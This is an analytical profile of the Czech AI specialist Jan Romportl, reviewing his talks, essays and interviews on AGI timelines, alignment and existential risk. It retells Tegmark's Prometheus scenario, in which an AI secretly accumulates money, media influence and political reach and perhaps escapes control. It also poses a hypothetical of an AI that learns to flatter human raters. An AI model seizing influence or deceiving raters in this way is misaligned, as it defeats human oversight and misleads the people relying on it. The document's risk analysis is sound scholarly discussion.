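# Jan Romportl's Czech Talks and Media Commentary on Artificial General Intelligence and Its Risks

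## Who Jan Romportl is and what he has said in public

Jan Romportl is a Czech artificial intelligence specialist who trained in cybernetics and philosophy and has worked mainly in industry since at least 2017. He builds and sells AI for a living, and is best known to the Czech public for talks and interviews about machines that could think as well as people or better. He was lecturing on the subject by June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. He expects such machines soon and thinks they could lead to catastrophe.

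Romportl often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI able to do the full range of tasks that people do with their minds, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Romportl defines it more strictly, as a non-biological system that can achieve any goal better than a human, according to the Czech technology paper Technický týdeník. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so a system that met Romportl's definition of AGI would already come close to superintelligence.

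Alignment means making an AI system's goals and values match those of people. This is difficult partly because people disagree about what their values are. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Romportl explained the idea to a university readership in 2020 using an everyday Czech verb. He said that humanity still has a chance to "walk off" a global catastrophe, even one that throws it back several centuries, but not an existential one.

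### Career

Romportl studied cybernetics (the science of control and communication in machines and living things) and artificial intelligence at the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen, and philosophy of science at its Faculty of Arts, according to the author's note to his 2020 essay, *Budoucnost naší budoucnosti* ("The Future of Our Future"). He and eight others wrote an interdisciplinary book, published by the university, which grew out of a seminar meant to get people from different disciplines talking to each other (Benediktová Větrovcová, Brabec and colleagues, 2012).

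*Jan Romportl vede AI ve firmě, která z Česka vyvíjí software*, a short 2026 news item by Brejlová on the Czech internet site Lupa.cz, gives the fullest summary of Romportl's career. Brejlová writes that he headed the department of human-machine interaction at the University of West Bohemia and also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She doesn't give the dates of his time at the institute or name his post there. The institute, which closed in 2024, was a small research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and much of the modern literature on existential risk came out of it. Its influence is clear in Romportl's 2020 essay, which is built around a book by one Oxford researcher, Toby Ord, whom he refers to by first name. The essay also treats Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the earlier landmark.

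By October 2017 he was at O2 Czech Republic, a telephone and internet operator. The abstract of a talk he gave that month, *Data Science a umělá inteligence v O2* (2017), describes ordinary commercial work with mobile network signals, web traffic, location data, television viewing and customer behaviour. He promised to explain where his team used deep learning and where it had to use simpler models whose results people can interpret. The abstract does not mention general AI. Eight months later his title was Chief Data Scientist, and he was also Chief Science Officer of a company called AI Startup Incubator.

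Brejlová says he spent seven years at O2 and built Dataclair.ai, the operator's AI centre, to a staff of forty. If those years were continuous, they ended by about autumn 2024. In an interview published by PPF, the investment group that owns O2, an O2 manager says Dataclair reinforced the operator's existing analytics department. So Romportl's longest job in the field was applying machine learning inside a large company, not training the kind of frontier models his forecasts concern. That experience is more relevant to what he says about AI in business than to what he says about when general AI will arrive.

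He has since advised the management of several large firms, including the network company CETIN, the sports results company Livesport, the lottery group Allwyn and the consultancy Deloitte. He also co-founded Elin.ai, a startup whose app is meant to help adolescents cope with difficult situations online. JSK Investments invested €420,000 in it, according to an earlier Lupa.cz headline that Brejlová links to. In August 2026, the business daily e15 described him in *Do tří let očekávám velké otřesy na trhu práce* as the head of Elin.ai and Deep Tech Partner at the investment firm Presto Ventures ("deep tech" means companies built on new science or engineering).

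He also kept ties to the university. In 2020 he was returning to Pilsen as a guest lecturer on the future, and in February 2025 Dobrovolná (2025) reported in *We'll never know if AI has consciousness, says Jan Romportl* that he was at the philosophy department.

In 2026 he also became AI and Data Director of Trask, a Czech software company with customers in banking, the car industry and energy. His work there will include Vela, a platform that uses AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to help develop software for large firms. The agents help with analysis, testing and documentation.

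Romportl also chairs the advisory board of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence. Brejlová writes that he won AI Personality of the Year in the safety category "last year", meaning 2025. The association gave out its prizes on 11 November 2025. According to the Czech Ministry of Justice, one of whose units won a prize, a jury of twenty and the public chose the winners in ten categories. But Dobrovolná had already called Romportl AI Personality of the Year 2024 in February 2025, so either he won in both years or one of the two writers has the year wrong. The prize is weak evidence of how outsiders rate him, because he holds office in the association that awards it.

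### Business interests

Romportl sells AI products and AI advice while warning that AI could destroy humanity. This could pull his public statements in either direction.

His business interests could lead him to exaggerate. A company needs an adviser more urgently if it believes general AI is a few years off, and a partner in a deep-tech investment firm benefits when other people think breakthroughs are near. He sometimes mentions his own product alongside a warning. In *Umlá inteligence napříč obory* (2025), a short interview for the Czech-English business magazine POSITIV Business & Style, he argued that social networks are built to manipulate their users and that the human mind cannot withstand the pressure. He said he tries to keep his own children away from them, and that he and his colleagues founded Elin.ai, a startup that uses AI to support mental health, for cases where that is no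 longer possible. His concern may be real, but it is also the sales argument for the startup.

The opposite incentive, to reassure customers, is less obvious. Banks and carmakers that buy AI agents want to hear that people remain in charge, and Brejlová reports that, by Trask's account, Vela leaves key decisions and checks to humans. A supplier who called for a halt to AI development would be arguing against his own business interests. It is more comfortable for him to place the danger in a future general AI than in the products on sale today, and most of Romportl's gravest warnings are about future general AI.

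Romportl was already lecturing on the values of a future AGI in 2018, when he listed O2 and the startup incubator as his employers, so his current jobs cannot have been the original source of his worry. But those earlier jobs were commercial too. Every known statement he has made about general AI dates from a time when he had some stake in the industry, so there are no earlier, disinterested statements to compare with his later ones.

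### Lectures, essays and interviews from 2018 to 2026

Most of the written record comes from the beginning and end of the period it covers, with very little in between. The earliest item is the slides of a lecture Romportl gave in June 2018, *Umělá inteligence v přirozeném světě* (2018) ("Artificial Intelligence in the Natural World"). The full set survives and covers topics from the history of AI to scenarios of life under a superintelligence. Much of the text is keywords without the spoken explanation, and several of the longer passages quote other people or retell someone else's story. The slides are therefore good evidence that he thought an idea worth presenting, but weaker evidence that he believed it.

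Romportl also made a remark to journalists that summer. Before the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, which its organiser dated to 22–25 August (GoodAI's *How far we are from AGI?* (2018)), Technický týdeník quoted Romportl, a guest of the conference, as saying that intelligence and values are independent of each other. The quotation is very short, but because it is direct, it is more reliable evidence than the slides.

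Romportl's 2020 essay for a University of West Bohemia publication is the best early source because it is a finished text in his own words. He introduces existential risk through Ord's book *The Precipice* and says that no Czech university is ready to prepare people to deal with it. AI is only one part of the essay's subject, and the essay contains no forecast of general AI.

He next appears more than four years later, in July 2024, as a guest on the Czech podcast Deep Talks, but only the title of that appearance is available in writing. According to *prg.ai newsletter #45*, the bulletin of a Prague AI initiative, he was due to open a business conference on 22 October 2024 with a conversation titled "Where we are and where we are going" with the computer scientist Michal Pěchouček. *prg.ai newsletter #46* announced him for a panel at the Czech insurers' association on 19 November, together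 with Alžběta Krausová and Miroslav Singer. *prg.ai newsletter #47* confirms that the panel took place and discussed AI in insurance and its ethics. None of the three issues quotes him.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of this gap. It may have changed Romportl's mind about something, as it did for many people in the field, but no readable interview from 2022 to 2024 has come to light that could show whether it did. Where his 2025 statements differ from the 2020 essay, the change may have come with ChatGPT, a year before it, or two years after.

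There is more material from January 2025 onward, starting with the Inside Talks podcast. The AI website of the University of West Bohemia summarized the podcast in one sentence on 24 January. According to that summary, Romportl spoke about both the risks and the opportunities of AI and compared it to technologies as fundamental as biotechnology and nuclear energy. Both technologies have brought large benefits, both can do harm on a very large scale, and states monitor both closely. One sentence is not enough to tell which of these similarities he had in mind, or to conclude that he was calling for nuclear-style controls.

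A month later, Romportl gave an interview on the university radio station Wéčko. Dobrovolná's short summary of 26 February quotes him directly, in English translation, on consciousness, the danger of AI that does not share human values, and the point of studying.

The report in Technický týdeník is undated. It covers a talk at Zážeh AI spolupráce (roughly, "Igniting AI Cooperation"), a conference the Czech AI association held at the Czech University of Life Sciences in Prague. *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, an account by the moderator of one of the panels, dates the conference to 27 March 2025 and mentions Romportl's keynote. He therefore gave the talk that day, and the newspaper report presumably appeared then or soon after.

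CNN Prima News ran almost the same text as Technický týdeník, so the talk reached beyond the specialist press. The two articles probably come from one original and count as one source. The important difference is that Technický týdeník has Romportl calling the arrival of general AI this decade likely, while CNN Prima News has him saying it will happen. Both are paraphrasing, so the direct quotations about Europe, companies and startups, which are the same in both articles, deserve more trust.

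Positiv magazine published its interview with Romportl in full in Czech and English in its second issue of 2025. The interview was recorded at an AI conference and has three questions. His first answer is one of his shortest statements of his main fear, which is general AI that does not share human goals and values.

The next readable interview, in e15, dates from 23 August 2026, but most of it is behind a paywall. The free part has three bullet points, a paragraph on his career and one quotation, which is a forecast about AI as a programmer. The bullet points are in the newspaper's words, not necessarily his.

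Romportl's largest known audience came from his appearance on Za Horizont, a Czech Television podcast. In September 2026 the journalist Jakub Szántó recommended the episode as disturbing, well informed and easy to follow. Szántó (2026) wrote that more than 280,000 people had taken an interest in it by 13 September. He linked to the video on YouTube, which counts views rather than people, so the number of separate viewers may be lower. The figure is still large for a country of about eleven million. The timing probably helped, since Szántó also remarked that many warnings about AI had appeared that week.

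The last item is an interview Romportl gave to the news site iDNES after a talk at an AI festival in Ostrava. Radio Impuls published the opening on 26 September as *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni* (2026), and the rest is for subscribers. The free text contains one answer and a highlighted quotation about AI and totalitarian regimes. The interviewer first told him that his talk had been rather scary and could have frightened a lot of people. Romportl replied that he was used to it and had been living with the subject for quite a while.

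## How he thinks general AI will arise, and when

Romportl opened his June 2018 lecture by asking whether we will reach superintelligence and, if so, whether that will be good. The first half of the lecture deals mostly with the first question, starting with a short history of AI and ending with two arguments he took from other people.

### A substrate for intelligence

On the slide about how AI comes into being, Romportl wrote that we create a substrate and intelligence emerges on top of it. In a neural network, the substrate is the computer hardware and the many simple, adjustable units running on it. Developers build and train this substrate, but they do not write the intelligence itself. It arises from the trained system, much as a traffic jam arises from the decisions of many drivers who don't intend to cause one.

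He contrasted this with symbolic AI, the older approach, in which programmers write down knowledge as symbols and rules for handling them. He began with the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten researchers hoped to make a significant advance in two months, and put it under the heading "exaggerated expectations". He considered the high point of symbolic AI to be Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible positions.

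His most concrete illustration of emergence is word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers by learning which words tend to appear near it. These lists can be added and subtracted. In one of Romportl's examples, Obama minus USA plus Russia gives Putin, although nobody had given the program a definition of "president". Other examples on the slide are closer to jokes, such as human minus animal equals ethics. This is good evidence that a network can learn a relation nobody wrote into it, but much weaker evidence that general intelligence will appear in the same way, because a program can learn thousands of such relations and still be unable to plan a trip.

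### Why neural networks began to work

Neural networks were not new in 2018. Romportl cited the universal approximation theorem, from around 1990. In its exact form, the theorem is that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. It guarantees that suitable settings exist but gives no way of finding them, so Romportl ends the slide by asking how to teach the network. His answer, on the next slides, is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in 1986. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, so that training can adjust every connection slightly to reduce that error.

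In Romportl's account, the main ideas were thirty years old, and growth in computing power had contributed far more to AI's sudden success than advances in machine learning methods. He also mentioned better and cheaper tools for developers, but he gave the most weight to computing power combined with AI's place in human culture. Fast mobile internet, personal devices and the habit of collecting huge amounts of data had put AI in constant contact with what people do and say. He described AI as part of semiosis, the process by which signs come to mean something.

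The slides include no measurements to support this ranking, but later events mostly fit it. The language models behind ChatGPT learned from enormous amounts of text that people had written for each other, which took enormous computing power. Better methods mattered too, because the models also needed the transformer, a new network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Romportl's ranking also conflicts with the view of the philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument he uses later in the lecture. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) held that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Whether more computing power is enough directly affects when general AI could arrive, because companies can't schedule a discovery the way they schedule chip purchases.

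### From seed AI to a living system

The next slide contains only the words "seed AI" and "the path to AGI". The term "seed AI" usually refers to a program that starts out modest but can improve itself, including its ability to make further improvements. The largest gap in the written version of the lecture is that it doesn't explain how developers would get from the networks of 2018 to such a program, though Romportl may have explained this aloud.

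He then described AGI as a living system, using three stages of life from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). "Hardware" here means a body, and "software" means everything the living thing knows and can do.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 | changes only by evolution | changes only by evolution | bacteria |
| Life 2.0 | changes by evolution | mostly changes during life, through learning and culture | humans |
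| Life 3.0 | the living system redesigns it | the living system redesigns it | AGI and superintelligence |

Romportl wrote that an AGI of this kind would maintain its complexity, reproduce itself or its parts, and keep modifying its hardware and software. It would keep its entropy (roughly, disorder) low by increasing the disorder around it, as animals do when they eat.

These conditions concern what keeps a system going and have little to do with how intelligent it is. A model that a company no longer updates after training could outperform every living scientist and still not meet the 2018 description, because it does not redesign itself. His later definition of AGI leaves out the biology and is based only on results.

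### From AGI to superintelligence

On another slide, Romportl asked "Will superintelligence arise from AGI?" and answered with two quotations. The older comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

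Good's argument starts with a machine that already beats everybody at everything, so it does not show how anyone would build the first one. Chalmers's version, Romportl's second quotation, adds the earlier steps. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

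1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised if human-level AI had arrived within thirty years, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. Romportl's slide leaves out the definitions of the two phrases, so someone who read only the slide could think Chalmers expected such AI much sooner than he did.

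A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest could do that. By adding "absent defeaters", Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing of this kind happens. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true. A discovery that intelligence cannot rise much above the human level would show that premise 3 is false, rather than count as a defeater.

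Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. Premise 2 requires only a modest improvement on a method that has already worked, while premise 3 requires improvements to continue across a gap as wide as the one between a mouse and a genius. It assumes that a more intelligent designer can make a correspondingly more intelligent successor, but returns might diminish. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

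The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised an objection of this kind. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that the argument defines each step as an increase of at least some fixed minimum size, so it does not describe a series of ever-smaller steps. That is correct, but a critic can still deny that machines will keep achieving increases of that size, and Chalmers accepts that this remains open to question.

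The history of computer chips partly supports the critic. Between 1971 and 2014 manufacturers kept doubling the capacity of chips about every two years, but only by putting far more money and people into research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period.

The best reply is that AI could supply the extra researchers. People take decades to train, whereas a company can copy a program as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Chalmers mentions this idea in a footnote on the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Such a population could keep progress fast even if each researcher achieved less. But it would need chips and electricity, so diminishing returns remain a serious reason to doubt how far and how fast an explosion would go.

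### What Romportl means by AGI

Romportl put no date on AGI in the 2018 slides. By 2025 he had given both a date and a definition, and what the date means depends on that definition.

Romportl defines general AI strictly, as a non-biological system that can achieve any goal better than a human. This wording comes from a reporter's paraphrase of his March 2025 talk, but he used nearly the same words in an interview with POSITIV Business & Style that year. The usual definition only requires a system to match people at mental work, although Bergmann and Downie (2024) note in the IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that researchers have not agreed on what exactly would qualify.

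An AI that could draft contracts, keep accounts, plan experiments and do every other kind of mental work about as well as a competent professional would be AGI in the usual sense, and it would transform the economy. It would still fail Romportl's test, because it would not do these things better than the professionals do. A system would also fail if people still achieved even one goal better than it did. "Any goal" seems to include physical goals, such as mending a roof, which the usual definition leaves out.

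In Chalmers's terms, Romportl's AGI is at least AI+, so when he predicts AGI, he is predicting that premises 1 and 2 will both have come true. A listener who knows the usual definition of AGI would assume he is predicting a good deal less.

### The forecasts

In March 2025 Romportl thought that the first AGI would probably arise within this decade, according to Technický týdeník. That leaves until about 2030.

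At the time, this put him closer to the heads of AI companies than to most academics. The day after his talk, Fortune (2025) published an article on the wide disagreement between the two groups. In it, Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, agreement among company leaders is weak evidence that they are right, because their optimism is partly why they work in those companies. Romportl never worked at one of them, but he had chosen a career in commercial AI.

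His second forecast is easier to check. He told e15 in August 2026 that "within the next year or two" AI would be an almost flawless and perhaps brilliant programmer, able to write any code that a human has ever written. That puts the deadline at August 2028 at the latest. The newspaper also paraphrased him as saying that he expected no slowdown and thought progress would keep accelerating for at least the next few years.

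Opinion about AI programmers had already shifted sharply. The podcast host Robert Wiblin said in 2026 that the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but called them "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

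By September 2026 even the computer scientist Cal Newport, a sceptic of the AI companies, granted that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with minimal issues (*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, 2026).

That fits the direction of the forecast, but daily use requires much less than the ability to write any code that a human has ever written. Having agents rebuild very large existing programs would be a closer test. Success would support that part of the forecast, though such work also suits AI best, since the old program shows what the new one should do. It is harder to establish that the code would be "almost flawless". The human checks Brejlová describes on Trask's Vela platform do not settle whether AI meets that standard, because customers may want somebody to be accountable however good the code is.

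The prediction that progress will keep accelerating is hard to check for another reason. In its summary of the interview, e15 reported that traditional benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, are becoming inadequate. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, its results can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

Romportl's date is not unusual for AGI itself. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. Legg means AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, so his estimate supports a forecast of ordinary AGI more than it supports Romportl's. The same is true of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction, which Chalmers cites, of human-level AI by 2030.

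Expert opinion on dates can change fast. Wiblin recorded a video on why many AI experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before, and opinion was already shifting again by the time he published it. Two older predictions that Chalmers lists proved wrong: Good's of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of an intelligence explosion by 2021. Today's forecasters have far more capable systems to judge from, which makes "this decade" a reasonable forecast for ordinary AGI, though still a bold one for a system that beats people at every goal, including physical ones.

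Newport is untroubled by today's coding agents and rejects the whole line of reasoning that leads to superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to build it, or even whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He calls the hope that models will program better versions of themselves a trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper.

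An idea's age does not count against it, and AI agents that write software, which did not exist in the 1960s, are now in daily use. Newport's stronger objection is that nobody has explained, in technical detail, how this would lead to superintelligence. Romportl's view of emergence partly answers this, because if intelligence arises from a trained substrate, developers can create it without first understanding it. Chalmers made a similar point to a critic who thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. He replied that machine learning might take a quite different route from human intelligence. But Romportl's view also makes his dates harder to defend, because developers who do not understand how an ability arises cannot easily predict when it will.

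## How he thinks general AI could go wrong

Romportl applied his idea of emergence to an AI's values as well as its abilities. In the 2018 lecture, he wrote that developers create only the substrate and that values will be among the things that emerge on top of it. If so, nobody can simply write good values into the system, and developers who fail to foresee an ability may also fail to foresee a goal.

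He treated this as part of the AI value alignment problem and also asked what humanity's values are. Even a developer with perfect control over training would have to settle disputed questions, such as how much people alive today should give up for future generations.

An example, which is not one of Romportl's, shows how the wrong value could emerge. Suppose a company wants a truthful assistant, so it rewards an AI for answers that human raters like. An AI that cares about truth would get good ratings, but so would one that cares only about approval, as long as the raters can't spot its flattering mistakes. The company might learn which one it had built only after people began to rely on it.

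Emergence alone doesn't make bad values likely, because a network trained on human writing could pick up human decency as well as grammar. Romportl's pessimism also depends on a claim he made in the summer of 2018, that intelligence and values are independent. If so, greater intelligence does not make a system kinder. In February 2025 he added, as Dobrovolná reported, that human values rest on our biological nature, while the intelligence we are creating is not biological. This is a reason not to expect human values to appear automatically, but it doesn't show that a machine could never learn them.

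When POSITIV Business & Style asked him in 2025 about AI's influence on human thinking, Romportl answered that the greatest risk was an AGI that did not share our goals and values. In the magazine's English version, such a system could threaten "the very survival of our civilisation"; in the slightly milder Czech, it could endanger the whole of civilisation. He complained that AI's abilities get enormous attention while far fewer people work on alignment.

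Others have made similar complaints. In a remark that CTU (2026) published in May, Michal Pěchouček, an AI researcher and rector of the Czech Technical University, said that the impact of research on AI ethics and safety does not match the speed of AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

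### Omega and Prometheus

To show how a superintelligence might arrive, Romportl retold the story that opens Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. An elite team called Omega inside a large technology company secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. It learns from the internet and within days becomes a very limited AGI. When Omega runs short of computing power, Prometheus earns money by doing small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Omega spends the money on more computers. Prometheus then trades on the stock exchange, writes hugely successful books and films under pseudonyms, and makes inventions that Omega sells through a network of startups.

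Omega's companies crush their competitors. Its media firms become ever better at manipulating public opinion, and its charitable projects, also run by Prometheus, increase its influence. Eventually the network reaches into governments all over the world. Romportl repeats through most of the story that Omega still has Prometheus under control, but adds "or perhaps not?" at the end.

Tegmark ends his version by asking what Omega plans to do with its power, while Romportl asks about the goals and values of Prometheus. Both questions matter, because nearly everything in the story could happen with a perfectly obedient AI, and a small, unelected group would then rule the world.

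The weakest part of the story is Omega's huge secret lead. In 2026 several companies are racing with comparable systems, so a firm whose AI suddenly dominated the stock market and the film industry would face rivals with similar tools. Competition makes it harder for one company to take over, but it also gives every company a reason to hurry.

Romportl then listed eleven possible relationships between humanity and superintelligence, also taken from Tegmark. They include a libertarian utopia, a benevolent dictator, a zoo in which AI keeps some people alive, and a conqueror that gets rid of humanity. In the "enslaved god" outcome, people confine a superintelligence and use it for their own purposes.

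That outcome is close to what Romportl recommended in 2025, when he said that AI must always be "just our tool" because otherwise it would probably destroy us. He also saw a moral problem with this, because if the system were conscious, people would be deliberately creating a being and keeping it as a permanent slave. There is a political problem too, since whoever controls the tool decides how it is used, and in the story Omega controls it.

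### Ord's one in six

In his 2020 essay, Romportl discussed AI as one of the dangers described in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Most existential catastrophes would mean extinction, but Romportl gave two examples that would not: a totalitarian order nobody can escape, and the exhaustion of all energy sources, which would return technology to a Neolithic level.

Ord put the chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, which Romportl compared to Russian roulette. Ord's figure for natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, is only about one in 10,000. Ord's numbers are careful but rough estimates, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

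Romportl was hopeful because he thought people create these dangers and so have it fully within their power to prevent them, although he expected prevention to be extremely difficult.

But "people" do not all act together. Stanciuc describes AI researchers who see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Game theorists would call this a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing course alone. Romportl used the term in his essay, though to describe totalitarian regimes. He is right that prevention is possible, since all the companies could stop together, but a single company may not be able to achieve it alone.

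### The ten percent

In his iDNES interview of September 2026, Romportl mentioned an estimate for a much shorter period. He said people from Anthropic had recently been posting figures on X such as a ten percent probability of an irreversible loss of control over AI within the next decade, and that such predictions had long been around in the field (Impuls). He did not say whether he shared this estimate.

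Romportl's number most likely comes from a post by Hubinger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The number, the company and the period match what Romportl said, but the event differs, because Hubinger was writing about extinction.

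That same week Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, did write about losing control. He expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported, but he gave no percentage. Romportl may have combined the two statements or had another post in mind. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions two unnamed current Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon.

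If Hubinger's post was the source, Romportl made it sound less frightening than it was. People could lose control over AI and survive.

He was right that such numbers are not new. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that in 2025 Anthropic's head Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These estimates are personal judgements about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger did not explain how humanity would die out, and he called the risk from existing models low, according to GDN Online.

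Romportl does not appear to have given a probability of his own. The closest he has come is a 2025 warning, reported by Dobrovolná, that humanity would probably not survive an AI that did not share human values by nature. Estimating the overall risk from this would also require knowing how likely he thinks AGI is to turn out misaligned, which he has not said.

### Comparing one in six with ten percent

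Ord's one in six covers a century, while the ten percent from Anthropic covers a decade. If the risk is the same every year and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in one decade, the chance of avoiding one for a century is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Ord's figure makes this 5/6, so *p* = 1 − (5/6)^(1/10), or about 1.8%. The ten percent from Anthropic is more than five times as high.

It would be wrong to conclude that the danger has grown fivefold since 2020, because the estimates measure different events.

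| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all human causes | existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Ord, AI only | existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% |
| Anthropic staff, as Romportl reported them | irreversible loss of control over AI | 10 years | 10% |

An engineered pandemic that wiped out humanity would count towards Ord's one in six, but it need not involve any loss of control over AI. An irreversible loss of control could also happen without a catastrophe. In the scenario *ai 2040*, people knowingly create a superintelligence that they can't control, after making sure that it is on their side, and they enjoy an extraordinarily good future.

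The constant yearly rate is also only a simplifying assumption, since the danger from AGI would probably be concentrated around the time it arrives. If all of Ord's one-in-ten AI risk fell within one decade, the risk for that decade would be 10%, close to Hubinger's figure.

### Twenty years of research

On the 2018 slide about values, Romportl described alignment as "research for 20+ years", which would put its completion in 2038 at the earliest. By 2025 he thought AGI would probably arrive before 2030. If both estimates are right, the first AGI will exist at least eight years before anyone knows how to give it suitable values.

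This is the most worrying consequence of his views, but it depends on a few words on a slide. He may have since changed his mind about the twenty years, and no later estimate of his is known. AI could also speed up the research, as it does in *ai 2040*. Even there, humanity has to stop AI from becoming more capable between 2035 and 2039 to finish alignment in time.

### Permanent totalitarianism

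Romportl's second danger is a regime that nobody can ever overthrow. His 2018 list included an outcome called "1984", which in Tegmark's book is a surveillance state run by people who ban research into superintelligence. In 2020 Romportl described regimes "like Orwell's *1984*, but even worse", so stable that society can't break out of their Nash equilibria. A citizen who rebels alone goes to prison and an officer who refuses orders alone loses his job, so both obey even if nearly everyone would prefer the regime to fall.

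Such an equilibrium need not last forever. In November 1989 hundreds of thousands of Czechs and Slovaks protested together, and the regime could not punish all of them. To become permanent, a regime would have to stop people from coordinating.

In 2026 Romportl told iDNES about what he called a new situation, in which AI can reinforce totalitarian regimes so that they no longer suffer from an inability to innovate. If such a regime arises somewhere, he said, AI can stabilise it permanently. This differs from Tegmark's "1984" scenario, in which the regime suppresses advanced AI.

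Romportl seems to argue that totalitarian regimes innovate badly, fall behind freer countries and eventually collapse, because new ideas need free discussion and people who dare to report failure. But an AI, on this argument, can do research without political freedom, so a regime that has one no longer falls behind.

The first step is partly true. The Soviet Union built excellent rockets but lagged far behind the West in computers and consumer goods. But unfree countries can innovate. China is a one-party state and one of the two leading powers in AI, as Goldbergerová (2026) notes in introducing an interview with Pěchouček. Because today's China is less closed than a fully totalitarian state, its example weakens Romportl's premise without refuting it.

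The second step is harder to defend. Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge fell to foreign armies, and the Czechoslovak regime fell once the Soviet Union would no longer send tanks to save it. North Korea has lasted since 1948 with a very poor economy. Weak innovation can help bring down a regime, but removing that weakness would not protect the regime from invasion or a split among its leaders.

AI might not cure the weakness either. The Soviet Union had outstanding geneticists, but its leaders suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories. A dictator could likewise ignore an AI's findings, or have it trained never to report anything unwelcome.

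A stronger argument that totalitarianism could become permanent is that AI would make dictators less dependent on people who can refuse orders. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and informers. AI could watch everyone, find organisers before they gather a following, and replace many of the people whose refusal would bring the regime down. Vladimír Mařík, who founded the Czech Technical University's institute of informatics and robotics, made a related point in an interview with the weekly Reflex (Bendová (2018), in *Zničí nás roboti?*). Asked whether we could lose our free society because of AI, he said that we could and that this was already happening, because the internet made it ever easier to influence how people think.

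Even then, a regime in one country would not destroy humanity's whole future unless it controlled the world, or at least prevented everyone else from building a better future without it. Romportl's phrase "arises somewhere" leaves out this condition. Reducing one of his two dangers can also worsen the other. Making AI obey its owners would reduce the risk of a machine takeover, but it would also give a dictator the obedient AI he needs.

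### A ban or a pause

Near the end of the 2018 lecture, Romportl wrote "so let's ban A(G)I!!!" and then asked how we would deal with the other existential risks. He had called AGI both an existential risk and a hope, the hope being that a superintelligence might stop a pandemic or solve the climate problem. On his last slide, he concludes that the only way to continue is to continue.

Ord's numbers, which came out two years later, do not support this answer. Černý and Wiedermann, in *Opravdu se máme bát umělé inteligence?* ("Should We Really Be Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?"), cite his figure of one in ten for the risk from AI alone. If the risk from all human causes together is one in six, the other human causes come to about 7%. A ban that worked would leave that 7%, while developing AGI would leave at least 10%, even if the AGI removed every other danger. On these figures, it would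 be safer to wait until alignment research had lowered the risk from AI.

But a ban would have to hold in every country for a very long time. Enforcing it might require the kind of surveillance state Tegmark described under "1984", so a ban could lead to the other outcome Romportl fears.

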